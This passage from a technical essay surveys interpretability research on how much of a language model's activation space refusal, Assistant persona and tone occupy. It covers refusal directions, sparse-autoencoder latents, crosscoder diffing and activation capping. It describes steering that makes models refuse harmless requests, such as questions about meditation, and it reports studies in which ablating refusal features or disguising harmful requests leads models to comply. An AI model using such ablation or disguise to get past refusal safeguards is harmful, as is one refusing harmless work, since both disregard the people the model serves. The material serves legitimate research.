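Finding one effective direction also does not rule out others. Arditi and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof and say their method of finding the direction is probably not the best one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* cites a later paper by Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, which found several independent directions that mediate refusal and together form "concept cones". A cone contains every mixture of its directions in positive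 amounts. A search for the single best direction will return only one, even if a whole cone of them controls refusal.

It is also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues caution that it might stand for harm or danger rather than refusal, which would fit Gemma's warning about yoga. An experiment in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* supports this. The researchers compared two directions:

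- from harmless requests that the model answered to harmful requests that it refused
- from harmless requests that the model answered to harmless requests that it wrongly refused

Both directions point from answering to refusing, so they should be similar if they reflect a pure refusal feature. Their cosine similarity was only about 0.10, although the second direction was less stable than the first. The first direction probably reflects mostly the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

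*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction in its title. According to *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, that paper suggests that harmfulness directions may already be present in earlier layers and at the last token of the user's request. Most measurements of refusal use the tokens just before the answer, so they could miss this earlier stage or merge it with the later one.

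A base model may already represent harm in order to predict text about it, and the refusal direction is also present in base models. If much of what researchers measure as refusal is a representation of harm that the model would have anyway, safety training adds fewer dimensions than the full count suggests.

### How sparse autoencoders separate the features

A direction computed from averages merges all the features that differ between two sets of prompts. Sparse autoencoders attempt to separate them. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the usual design. An encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of latents f, and a decoder uses them to rebuild the activation:

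f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction for one latent. The function σ sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a threshold, which training adjusts separately for each latent. Training reduces

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

where ‖f‖₀ is the number of latents that are not zero. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few latents. For Qwen3 1.7B, He and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, with targets of 80 or 160 active at a time.

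Researchers can use the trained dictionary to steer the model along the direction of a single latent. He and colleagues used one example of a refusal to find a suitable latent in Qwen3 4B. When they strengthened it, the model refused 95 percent of unsafe XSTest requests, up from 69 percent, but it also refused 52 percent of safe ones, up from 3 percent. Like the refusal direction, this latent controls refusal but doesn't distinguish well between requests the model should and shouldn't answer.

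To look for shared features, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* ranks latents by how much more often they are active on requests the model refused than on harmless ones it answered. The average direction of the top 10 latents was enough to steer Gemma and Llama toward refusal. Some latents recur across all 11 kinds of refusal. Others appear in only a few kinds and match a style or domain, such as legal disclaimers or short replies in which the model says it doesn't understand.

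The size of the shared core is less certain, because the figures in the paper's appendix conflict. At each of three layers, the researchers listed the top 1,000 of Gemma's 16,384 latents for each of 11 kinds of refusal. According to the appendix, 878, 893 and 882 latents are on all 11 lists, or about 5 percent of the dictionary. But in the appendix's pairwise comparisons, the two lists with the least overlap share only 787, 767 and 731 latents. Any latent on all 11 lists must be on both of those, so the core cannot be larger than these lower figures.

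Even the lower figures are probably too high. At layer 20, the lists for XSTest and incomplete requests share 849 of their 1,000 latents, although the two directions are almost at right angles there. Perhaps far fewer than 1,000 latents have much to do with refusal. The rest of each list would then be latents whose activity barely differs between the two groups of requests, and these could easily be the same in every list.

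Some of the shared latents may not represent refusal either. The researchers had GPT-4 label latents based on the prompts that activated them most. It labeled one latent "Commissioned public-harm communications" on the combined data and "Unsupported modality request" on a set of prompts about things the model cannot do. This latent might represent something more general, such as a request to produce a particular kind of content.

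### Harm features, refusal features and backups

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the latents for harm and refusal are separate in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of seven categories of harmful request, they took the 10 latents closest to the refusal direction in every layer, then kept the 20 that most affected whether the model began its answer with a refusal. Seven latents in Gemma and 10 in Llama were among the 20 for every category.

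Suppressing these common latents stopped more refusals than suppressing the latents specific to a category, even on requests from that category. In Llama, suppressing only the specific ones had almost no effect. Yeo and colleagues conclude that the common latents represent refusal and the specific ones represent kinds of harm.

They then tested whether the harm latents activate the refusal latents. Suppressing the harm latents reduced the activity of the refusal latents by 48 percent in Gemma and 51 percent in Llama. Suppressing random sets of 100 times as many latents reduced it by only 5 percent in Gemma and 19 percent in Llama. The harm latents therefore seem to come earlier in the computation and help cause the refusal.

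Disguised requests provide more evidence that a model can represent harm without refusing. Yeo and colleagues compared plain harmful requests that a model refused with disguised versions that it complied with. In Llama, the disguise reduced the activity of refusal latents by 40 percent but reduced the activity of harm latents by only 10 percent. The model apparently still represented the harm but no longer connected it fully to refusal. In Gemma, the reductions were 73 and 49 percent, so the separation was less clear.

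These small counts result partly from the method. Yeo and colleagues kept only 20 latents per category, chosen from those closest to a single refusal direction, and they acknowledge that they may have missed others. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) reports a wider search in the same two models. For each of 861 harmful requests, the researchers looked for a small set of latents whose removal made the model comply. Across all requests, they found 110 latents in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. The Gemma figure is a total over many prompts and layers, so it doesn't show how many latents take part in any one refusal.

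Of these latents, 77 of the 110 in Llama and 1,656 of the 2,538 in Gemma were inactive on the requests where they seemed to matter. Removing an inactive latent should have no effect, but when Prakash and colleagues ablated only the active ones, the number of requests on which the ablation worked fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. They conclude that removing the active latents caused some of the inactive ones to switch on and take over. Such backups make it hard to measure refusal by removing one feature at a time, since each removal can change which features are active.

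Some of the apparent backups may be side effects of the ablation. In Llama, 74 percent of them became active on special formatting tokens, and almost all of those did so on the marker that opens the text. Yeo and colleagues had excluded this token from their analysis because its activations are abnormally large and uninformative. Many of the backups also have labels related to punctuation or programming. But strengthening the backups in Gemma made the model call meditation harmful and, at higher strengths, refuse to discuss it, so at least some of them do seem to be connected to refusal.

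### Why counts of latents are uncertain

The number of latents depends partly on the size of the dictionary. A small dictionary might have a single latent for requests to break the law, while a larger one has separate latents for theft, fraud and hacking. Researchers call this feature splitting, and in this example it would triple the count without any change in the model.

A related problem is feature absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, the general latent for lawbreaking might stay inactive on requests about hacking because the hacking latent activates instead. Researchers who looked only at the general latent would conclude that the model doesn't treat hacking as illegal. When He and colleagues replaced the outputs of attention layers with reconstructions, the larger dictionary preserved the model's performance less consistently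 than the smaller one. They suspect that splitting and absorption explain this result.

The latents an autoencoder learns also depend on its random starting point. Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different starting points share only about 30 percent of their latents. A count of features from one autoencoder may therefore reflect that autoencoder as much as the language model.

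The autoencoder's reconstruction x̂ is also incomplete. The activation is x = x̂ + ε, where the error ε belongs to no latent and may contain part of the refusal signal. Prakash and colleagues add ε back after removing latents, so any refusal signal in it survives. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* replaces the activation with the edited reconstruction, and discarding ε could by itself change the model's behavior. Even a small error can affect the model's predictions. In the Qwen3 models, allowing more active latents had little effect on how much of the variance the autoencoder reconstructed, but it generally improved the predictions the model made from the reconstruction.

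Finally, an autoencoder of this kind describes only one layer at a time. A refusal feature that persists through ten layers can appear as a different latent in each layer's dictionary. Adding up latents across layers can therefore count the same feature several times, while studying a single layer can miss features that act elsewhere. Most of these problems probably also affect crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on two models at once.

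### How much of the stream refusal uses

The cosines in Gemma allow a rough estimate of how many dimensions refusal uses. Eleven directions can span up to 11 dimensions, but they span fewer in effect if they largely overlap. One common measure divides the square of their number by the sum of all their squared cosines, counting each direction's cosine of 1 with itself:

n² / Σ cos² = 121 / 49.6 ≈ 2.4

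The result would be 11 if the directions were all at right angles to each other and 1 if they were identical. A value of 2.4 means they vary about as much as two or three equally important, independent directions would. The table compares this with the other estimates, using a stream 4,096 numbers wide, the width of Llama 3.1 8B's.

| Basis for the estimate | Number | Share of 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
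| The single direction of Arditi and colleagues | 1 | 0.02% |
| Effective number among the 11 directions | 2.4 | 0.06% |
| All 11 directions | 11 | 0.27% |
| Latents for seven kinds of harm in Llama, from Yeo and colleagues | At most 80 | 2.0% |
| Latents for all requests in Llama, from Prakash and colleagues | 110 | 2.7% |

The most reasonable estimate for refusal in these models seems to be 2 to 11 dimensions, or about 0.05 to 0.3 percent of the residual stream. One dimension is too few, because ablating a single direction leaves most refusals of unclear or impossible requests in place, and the models seem to represent harm and refusal at least partly separately. More than 11 is possible, since the number of directions found depends on how many kinds of refusal the researchers chose to study.

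The last two rows are better treated as generous upper limits, because they add up latents from different layers and assume that every latent needs its own dimension. That assumption can be very unrealistic. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, the 2,538 latents outnumber the stream's 2,304 dimensions. If the 110 latents in Llama shared space as efficiently as the randomly packed features in the earlier estimate, they would take up only about 6.5 dimensions, or 0.16 percent of the stream.

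These figures come from models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, except that Arditi and colleagues also found the single direction in models of up to 72 billion. Larger models may have more elaborate or redundant refusal mechanisms. Backup features could take up more capacity than a count of activations suggests. They leave the residual stream free for other uses while inactive, but the model still needs weights to detect when to switch them on.

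## Comparing a base model and its chat version feature by feature

To find out which features post-training added, researchers compare the features of the chat model and its base model directly, which they call model diffing. Counting the chat model's refusal features isn't enough, because the base model may already have had some of them, and those take up no new room. The main tool for model diffing is the crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024).

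### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for two models. Researchers run the same text through both models and record the activations at the same layer. The encoder reads both vectors and produces a single list of latent activations f. Each latent j has two directions, u_j for the base model and v_j for the chat model, and the decoder uses them to rebuild both vectors (leaving out constants):

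ĥ_base = Σ_j f_j u_j

ĥ_chat = Σ_j f_j v_j

Because f_j is the same for both models, a latent that helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations should end up with a base direction of length zero. The relative length of the two directions measures this:

Δ_j = ½ (1 + (‖v_j‖ − ‖u_j‖) / max(‖v_j‖, ‖u_j‖))

Δ is 1 when the base direction has length zero, ½ when the two directions are equally long, and 0 when the chat direction has length zero. Researchers usually call a latent chat-only if Δ is at least 0.9, so its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. A shared latent has Δ between 0.4 and 0.6, so its shorter direction is at least four fifths as long as its longer one.

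Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell clearly into shared, base-only and chat-only groups. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 latents of its own, or about 0.4 to 0.5 percent of the dictionary. The researchers could not readily interpret most of these, which gave some reason to doubt that they were real features specific to one model.

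### Why most chat-only latents were artifacts

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on Gemma 2 2B, at layer 13 of 26. The dictionary had 73,728 latents, 32 for each of the residual stream's 2,304 dimensions. With the same kind of training loss that Lindsey and colleagues used, 3,176 latents (4.3 percent) appeared to be chat-only.

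That loss adds a penalty to the reconstruction error:

λ Σ_j f_j (‖u_j‖ + ‖v_j‖)

The penalty can make a latent look chat-only in two ways even when the base model has the same feature. Minder and colleagues call one of these complete shrinkage. If a feature is weaker in the base model, reconstructing it there may reduce the error by less than it increases the penalty, so training shrinks the base direction to zero. The feature is still in the base model's activations, but the crosscoder no longer reconstructs it.

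The other is latent decoupling. Suppose both models have a feature for apologies. The crosscoder could use one shared latent, with a penalty of f(‖u‖ + ‖v‖), or a base-only latent and a chat-only latent that are active together, with a penalty of f‖u‖ + f‖v‖. The two penalties are equal, so the loss doesn't favor the shared latent, and a feature that both models have can be counted as chat-only.

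To detect these artifacts, Minder and colleagues developed a check called latent scaling. For each supposedly chat-only latent, they find the multiplier β for which β f_j v_j best fits the base model's activations, and do the same for the chat model. The ratio ν = β_base/β_chat is near 0 if the base model's activations contain almost none of the feature and near 1 if both models have it equally. They compute this ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder misses, where a high ratio indicates shrinkage, and the part it reconstructs, where a high ratio indicates decoupling. By this check, 2,132 of the 3,176 latents (67 percent) were false positives, with a ratio above 0.6.

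The researchers then trained a second crosscoder with a different rule, BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latents, 100 per token on average, and sets the others to zero. This rule has no penalty on length, so training does not favor shrinking a useful base direction. It also discourages decoupling, because two latents for one feature use up two of the 100 places. This crosscoder had 134 chat-only latents, or 0.18 percent of the dictionary, and only one of them was a false positive.

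Minder and colleagues found the same pattern in four other pairs of models:

| Models compared | Apparent new latents, older loss | False positives among them | New latents, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 96% | 0 |
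| A 1.5B Qwen reasoning model, before and after further reinforcement learning | 59 | 98% | 0 |

Medical training produced no latents of its own, though it presumably taught the model some medicine. A model can store new facts in its weights without a new direction at the layer researchers examine, so a low count of new latents doesn't show that training used little storage.

The figure of 134 also depends on the choice of cutoff. With latent scaling instead of relative length, the BatchTopK crosscoder has 301 latents with both ratios below 0.2, 979 with both below 0.4, and 2,035 (2.8 percent of the dictionary) with both below 0.6. Many features seem to be present in both models but considerably stronger in the chat model, and no particular cutoff separates these from new features.

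The corrected method may miss some new features too, because a crosscoder has a limited number of latents and training favors shared ones. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, is favored over a chat-only latent that reduces it by 1.0 in one. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues describe the same competition in Anthropic's models in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. Latents exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. They suggest that an exclusive latent has to cover more inputs to reduce the error enough to be learned. When they reserved some latents for shared features and penalized those less, most of the exclusive latents became interpretable.

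This bias matters for refusal, which is inactive on most text. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary crosscoders, including those with BatchTopK, consistently miss the small, rare changes that narrow fine-tuning makes. Their version adds a loss for predicting the difference between the two models' activations and doesn't let shared latents contribute to that prediction. Using it on models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, they found latents that control behaviors such as hiding a secret word, with one or two latents typically accounting for most of the effect.

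### How much of the chat model's behavior the latents explain

A latent could be specific to the chat model and still have no effect on its answers. To test for such effects, Minder and colleagues built a hybrid of the two Gemma models. They took the base model's activations at layer 13, added the contributions of chosen latents, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then used KL divergence to measure how far the hybrid's next-token probabilities were from the chat model's across 512 conversations.

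Using all the latents closed 59 percent of the gap over whole responses and 78 percent over tokens two through ten. The gap was more than three times as large over those early tokens, which fits other evidence that chat training changes the start of an answer most.

The researchers also ranked the latents by Δ, took the top 3,176, and tested the two halves separately. Over the first nine tokens, the more chat-specific half closed 50 percent of the gap and the other half closed 6 percent, so Δ is a good guide to which latents matter. But the 134 chat-only latents make up 8 percent of the 1,588 in the more chat-specific half, so the experiment doesn't show how much they do by themselves.

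The crosscoder's latents miss a large part of the difference between the models. When Minder and colleagues gave the hybrid only the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct, it closed slightly more of the gap over whole responses than all the latents had, but much less over the early tokens. The unreconstructed part could contain many weak features that are new in the chat model, or finer detail about shared ones. Any count of chat-only latents leaves out these new features, so it could be well below the true total. The gap also excludes anything that post-training changed after layer 13, because the hybrid uses the chat model's own later layers.

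### What the chat-only latents represent

Minder and colleagues describe 15 of the 134 chat-only latents in detail, and five of those 15 concern refusal. One responds to requests for harmful instructions. It is strongly active when a user asks how to build a bomb and inactive when a user asks why men are so evil. Another responds to stereotypes about groups of people and shows the opposite pattern on these two questions. A third responds to sensitive topics in general, a fourth to harmful content in the user's message, and a fifth becomes active after the model has refused.

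Steering with these latents produces different refusals. When the researchers asked how to make cheese and strengthened the latent for harmful instructions, the model said it could not give instructions because cheesemaking requires special knowledge and safety precautions. When they strengthened the stereotype latent, it warned against stereotypes about the topic. In both cases, it still went on to discuss cheesemaking. Like the separate refusal directions in larger Gemma and Llama models, these latents seem to represent different reasons to refuse, and none of them controls the whole answer.

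The other ten latents have more to do with being an assistant than with safety. One responds to personal questions, with an activation of 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?" Two respond to false claims by the user. Another is active when the user asks for information the model can't access, such as today's gold price, but not when the user asks what determines that price. The rest respond to missing details, jokes, requests to summarize or rewrite a text, and how long or detailed an answer the user wants.

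About 40 percent of the chat-only latents are active mainly on template tokens, which mark where each turn of a conversation begins and ends. These tokens have a large effect on the model's answers. When Minder and colleagues used the chat model's activations only at these tokens and the base model's everywhere else, the hybrid matched the chat model at least as well as it did when they used the more chat-specific half of the latents instead.

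This probably reduces how much the new latents interfere with other features. Since each token has its own vector, a latent active on a marker doesn't overlap with features active on the words of the question. It can still interfere with other information stored at the marker, which may include a summary of the request.

### New features or old features in new places

Even a perfect crosscoder would label some features the base model already has as chat-only. Suppose the base model has a direction for apologizing, which is active in customer-service emails. The chat model uses the same direction for those emails and also when it is about to refuse. A latent has only one activation for both models, so it cannot be active in one and inactive in the other. The crosscoder therefore needs a shared latent for the emails and a chat-only latent for the refusals, although both point the same way.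 Latent scaling would not flag the chat-only latent, because the base model's activations don't contain the apology direction on those prompts.

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish such repurposed features from ones the model learned during chat training. This is the most important limitation for questions about capacity, because a new feature needs its own direction, which takes room from other features. A repurposed feature uses its existing direction, so it doesn't have to displace anything in the residual stream, though it adds interference on the inputs where it is newly active, and the model needs some weights to activate it there.

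The older Gemma crosscoder shows that repurposing does occur. It contained 109 pairs of latents, one chat-only and one base-only, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60 percent of the pairs, the two latents were mostly active on different inputs, so the models seem to represent some concepts in the same way but use them in different situations.

In the BatchTopK crosscoder, by contrast, no chat-only latent had a cosine above 0.9 with any shared or base-only latent. This makes it less likely that the 134 are old features with new triggers. They could still be mixtures of several old features, or old features that the dictionary has no latent for.

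Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied the same problem with artificial activations. They gave two models the same set of features and varied how often each feature was active in both at once. When a feature was rarely active in both, the crosscoder represented it as exclusive to one model, and each model had a similar number of these exclusive features. Their comparisons of real Claude models also produced nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents, so changes in when old features are active may explain part of that result. The BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma has 134 chat-only latents and five base-only ones. That imbalance suggests that chat training added something, although it could also arise if the chat model uses old features in more places while keeping their old uses.

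Repurposing can also affect shared latents. In Claude 3 Sonnet, almost all shared latents had closely aligned directions in the base and chat models, but a few thousand had unrelated or even opposed directions. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the chat model uses those concepts in a new way.

### Later tests of what is new

Kassem and colleagues' method includes a more direct test, steering the base model. They take a direction that the crosscoder found in the fine-tuned model and add it to the base model's activations. If the base model then shows the behavior, its later layers were already able to use that direction, and fine-tuning only had to activate it. They cite earlier evidence of this for emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the base model might have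 the feature in a slightly different direction.

*Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, starts from the base model's features instead. It trains a dictionary on the model before fine-tuning and then fine-tunes the dictionary as well, so researchers can follow how each original feature changes.

*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a single skill can combine old and new features. It compares Qwen2.5 3B before and after reinforcement learning that taught it to call software tools. The comparison uses a crosscoder that reserves part of its dictionary for each model. Strengthening one latent reserved for the trained model raised its rate of correct tool choices by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts.

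The untrained model never chose the right tool in the required way. When the researchers passed its activations through the crosscoder, it named the right tool 6.8 percent of the time on average but never produced the required format. Shportko and colleagues infer that the choice of tool depends partly on shared directions, while the format depends on new ones. This is weak evidence about the untrained model, because the crosscoder learned from both models and may have supplied some of the ability.

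Two other studies from 2026 suggest that post-training leaves most representations in place, at least in the middle of the network:

- *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on Dream 7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Autoencoders trained on the base model worked almost as well in the instruction-tuned version as ones trained on that version, except at the deepest layer.
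- *Represented but misread* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of one version of a model and tested them on the other, mostly in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They transferred well on the tokens of a text. At the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, they transferred worse in deeper layers, but classifiers trained on each version could still recover the information.

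One would expect the second result if post-training rearranges information without deleting it. Neither result rules out a few new safety features, because these might hardly affect an average over ordinary text.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to larger models. Minder and colleagues studied only the middle layers of models with up to 8 billion parameters. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) includes a model with 20 billion parameters, but it compares models from different developers, and the differences between them may not come from post-training.

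### How much room the new latents could take

If the 73,728 latents in the Gemma dictionary shared the stream's 2,304 dimensions equally, each would have 1/32 of a dimension, and the 134 chat-only latents would take up about 4 dimensions, or 0.18 percent. Minder and colleagues found that chat-only latents often activate more frequently than shared ones, and superposition theory predicts that frequent features get larger shares. If each chat-only latent had a whole dimension, together they would take up 5.8 percent.

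It is unclear how much of this would be for refusal. The five refusal latents that Minder and colleagues describe would take up between 0.16 and 5 dimensions, or at most 0.2 percent of the stream, but the 119 chat-only latents they don't describe in detail may include others. If a third of all 134 concerned refusal, the same share as among the 15 they describe, they would take up between about 1.4 and 45 dimensions, or at most 2 percent. That is only a rough guide, because the researchers chose those 15 for being interpretable. The earlier estimate of 2 to 11 dimensions for refusal falls within this range, although it also includes features that the base model may already have had.

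## How much of the activations the Assistant persona and tone account for

Ten of the 15 chat-only latents that Minder and colleagues describe have more to do with being an assistant than with refusing. If any trained behavior takes up much capacity, persona and tone are better candidates than refusal, because a model almost always answers as the Assistant, in the Assistant's tone, but refuses only occasionally. One measurement seems to support this. In three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters, the directions that distinguish personas account for between a fifth and a third of the variance in activations during ordinary replies.

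### From 275 roles to a few dimensions

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) made that measurement in *The Assistant Axis*. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from another language model, they listed 275 roles, such as gamer, consultant, oracle and hive, and wrote five prompts to assign each role. They also prepared 240 questions whose answers should depend on the speaker's character, such as how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work. Pairing each prompt with each question gave 1,200 responses per role.

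A separate model judged whether each response played the role fully, played it partly while still identifying as an AI, or didn't play it at all. For each role, the researchers averaged the middle-layer activations over all response tokens, with separate averages for full and partial role-play. They dropped any average based on fewer than ten responses, which left 377 to 463 role vectors per model.

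They then subtracted the mean of these vectors and ran a principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. A few components were enough to explain 70 percent of the variation among roles:

| Model | Width of the stream | Role vectors | Components for 70% | Share of the width |
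|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 4,608 | 448 | 4 | 0.09% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 5,120 | 463 | 8 | 0.16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8,192 | 377 | 19 | 0.23% |

The leading component has nearly the same meaning in all three models, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and bards, ghosts and leviathans at the other. When the models answered as themselves, their average activation was 3 percent of the full range away from the most extreme role at the consultants' end. On the other leading components it was much nearer the middle. Lu and colleagues therefore interpret this component as closeness to the default Assistant. For their later experiments they used a similar direction that is simpler to compute, which they call the Assistant Axis. It is the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average of the fully played roles.

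The number of components is small partly because of the method. Averaging over 1,200 responses removes everything that doesn't vary consistently with the role, and the 70 percent threshold leaves out many weaker components. Lu and colleagues also expect that their list of roles misses some dimensions of persona. Even so, *Where is the Mind?* (2026) treats the low dimensionality as a good sign that personas form a structured space inside a model.

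### A fifth to a third of the variance

Lu and colleagues analyzed 18,777 Assistant responses from a public collection of chat conversations to see how much the persona components matter in normal use. The components explained 19.4 to 33.6 percent of the total variance in the activations, depending on the model. The researchers think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the responses.

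The paper does not state how many components this range includes, and the number greatly affects how surprising the result is. If the range includes only the 4 to 19 components in the table, about 0.1 to 0.2 percent of the dimensions carry a fifth to a third of the variance. If it includes every component, the persona space covers 5 to 10 percent of the dimensions, and its share of the variance is much less surprising.

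The 19 to 34 percent probably overstates how much of the variance is due to persona, because part of it may come from differences in topic, which a model has to represent whatever persona it has. In another experiment, the content of the user's latest message predicted more than half of the variation in where the reply fell on the Assistant Axis. Coding questions and practical instructions kept the model near the Assistant end, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own experience moved it away. A large sample of real conversations contains all of these.

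### Why variance is not room

The total variance of the activations is the sum of the variances along all the dimensions of the stream, but each dimension counts once toward the width no matter how much variance it has. Suppose a stream is 4,096 numbers wide, and activations have a standard deviation of 40 along one persona direction and 1 along each of the others. The persona direction then has a variance of 1,600, and the other 4,095 directions have a combined variance of 4,095. The persona direction therefore carries 28 percent of the variance in 0.02 percent of the dimensions.

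Whether such a strong signal disturbs other features depends on the angle between their directions and the persona direction. A layer that reads along a direction with cosine c to the persona direction picks up c times the persona signal. For a random direction, c² averages 1/4,096, so the persona adds about 1,600/4,096 ≈ 0.39 to the variance of the reading, and everything else adds about 1. The persona therefore causes 28 percent of the noise, the same as its share of the total variance.

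But training sets the directions that layers read along, so they aren't random. If the layers read at right angles to the persona direction, the interference disappears and the other features lose one dimension. A strong source of noise also creates strong training pressure to make this adjustment. Variance therefore measures how much interference there would be without any adjustment. To avoid that interference, the model must give up some dimensions, which would be 4 to 19 for the components in the table.

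Directions with little variance can also be very important for a model's predictions. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, tested this in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters and a stream 768 numbers wide. Salfati kept only the directions with the most variance in the middle layers and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

| Dimensions kept | Variance kept | Perplexity |
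|---|---|---|
| 768 | 100% | 47 |
| 256 | About 99.9% | 145 |
| 64 | About 99% | 524 |
| 8 | About 95% | 3,441 |

Removing 512 dimensions that together held about 0.1 percent of the variance tripled the perplexity. In Mistral 7B, the 128 directions with the most variance in a middle layer overlapped by 4 percent with the 128 that best predicted the final layer's output, compared with about 3 percent for two random sets of that size. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, concludes that researchers need to measure variance and behavioral effects separately.

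Given these results, persona could account for most of the variance in a model's activations while most of the model's knowledge is stored in dimensions that vary less. The results don't show that this happens in the three models Lu and colleagues studied, since nobody has removed the persona components from those models and measured the effect on perplexity.

### The same axes in the base model

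Lu and colleagues tested whether post-training created the persona dimensions in Gemma 2 27B by running the chat model's role-play responses through the base model and repeating the analysis. The top three components in the two models had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83, which suggests that post-training did not create the dimensions. The two models' vectors for each role had a cosine similarity above 0.99, but this is weaker evidence if the researchers compared them before subtracting the mean, because average activations have a lot in common whatever the role.

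The base model was reading text that the chat model had written, so the test shows that it can tell these personas apart, but not that it would produce them. In a steering experiment, the researchers added the Assistant Axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B to the base versions as these completed sentences such as "My job is to". The base models then described themselves more often as therapists or consultants and less often as having a religious purpose, so their later layers could evidently already use the direction.

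Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters in the pretraining text and that post-training adds associations, such as being an AI. This fits less neatly with the result for Llama 3.1 70B, where, unlike in Llama 3.3 70B, the leading component didn't clearly separate Assistant-like roles from others.

How much capacity the persona takes up depends mainly on whether post-training adds a new axis or selects a position on an existing one. A base model needs to represent who is speaking because it predicts text by all kinds of writers. If post-training only moves the usual position toward the consultants' end of that axis, it needs no new dimensions, and bias terms can produce a constant shift. The persona components could then account for a third of the variance in a chat model even though post-training had added almost nothing to them.

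Further training can also reduce the number of dimensions that personas use. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) examines a 94-layer Qwen3 model after fine-tuning on insecure code, which can cause emergent misalignment. It measures the effective number of dimensions among prompted personas as

PR = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

where λ_i is the variance along component i. This is the same kind of measure as the effective number of refusal directions. Moving every persona by the same amount would leave PR unchanged, but it fell, especially near the output. The comparison rests on one training run per condition, and it doesn't show whether the model used the vacated dimensions for anything else.

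### Holding a model near the Assistant end

If other abilities relied on the variation along the Assistant Axis, restricting that variation should lower scores on ordinary tests. Lu and colleagues restricted it in Qwen and Llama with a method they call activation capping, which changes the activation vector h to

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where v is the Assistant Axis and τ is a minimum value. If the activation already extends at least τ along the axis, nothing changes. Otherwise, the edit raises it to τ. The researchers set τ near the typical value for the default Assistant and applied the edit at every token, in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

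They tested the edited models on 1,100 prompts that assign a persona likely to comply with a harmful request. Without capping, the three models gave harmful responses to such prompts 65 to 89 percent of the time. Capping cut the rate by nearly 60 percent. It did not reduce performance on GSM8K, MMLU Pro (a harder version of MMLU), IFEval (which tests whether a model follows precise instructions) or EQ-Bench (which tests emotional intelligence). The researchers included EQ-Bench because they suspected that capping might weaken such skills.

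Some settings raised scores slightly. But the researchers tried many combinations of layers and τ and chose the one that best balanced safety and these benchmarks, so the result shows what the method can achieve at its best. Small effects would also be hard to detect, since switching to different software for running the models lowered scores by 2 to 3 percent in a related experiment.

Capping suggests that these abilities don't depend on the model moving away from the Assistant end of the axis. Like ablating the refusal direction, it can't show whether the axis displaces anything, because neither method retrains the model.

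### Tone as a set of directions

Tone overlaps with persona, but the same Assistant can be terse or chatty. Lu and colleagues repeated their analysis with 240 traits in place of roles. Many of these traits describe a way of speaking, such as concise, casual, poetic or bombastic. For each trait, they took the average activation across responses to prompts that encouraged it and subtracted the average across responses to prompts that discouraged it.

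Traits need as few dimensions as roles in Gemma, and fewer in Qwen and Llama. Four components explain 70 percent of the variation among trait vectors in Gemma and Qwen, and seven do so in Llama. The leading component runs roughly from calm and conscientious to flippant and impulsive, and others run from literal to poetic or from casual to erudite. Adding the role and trait components together, without correcting for their probable overlap, gives 8 dimensions in Gemma, 12 in Qwen and 26 in Llama, or at most about 0.3 percent of the stream's dimensions.

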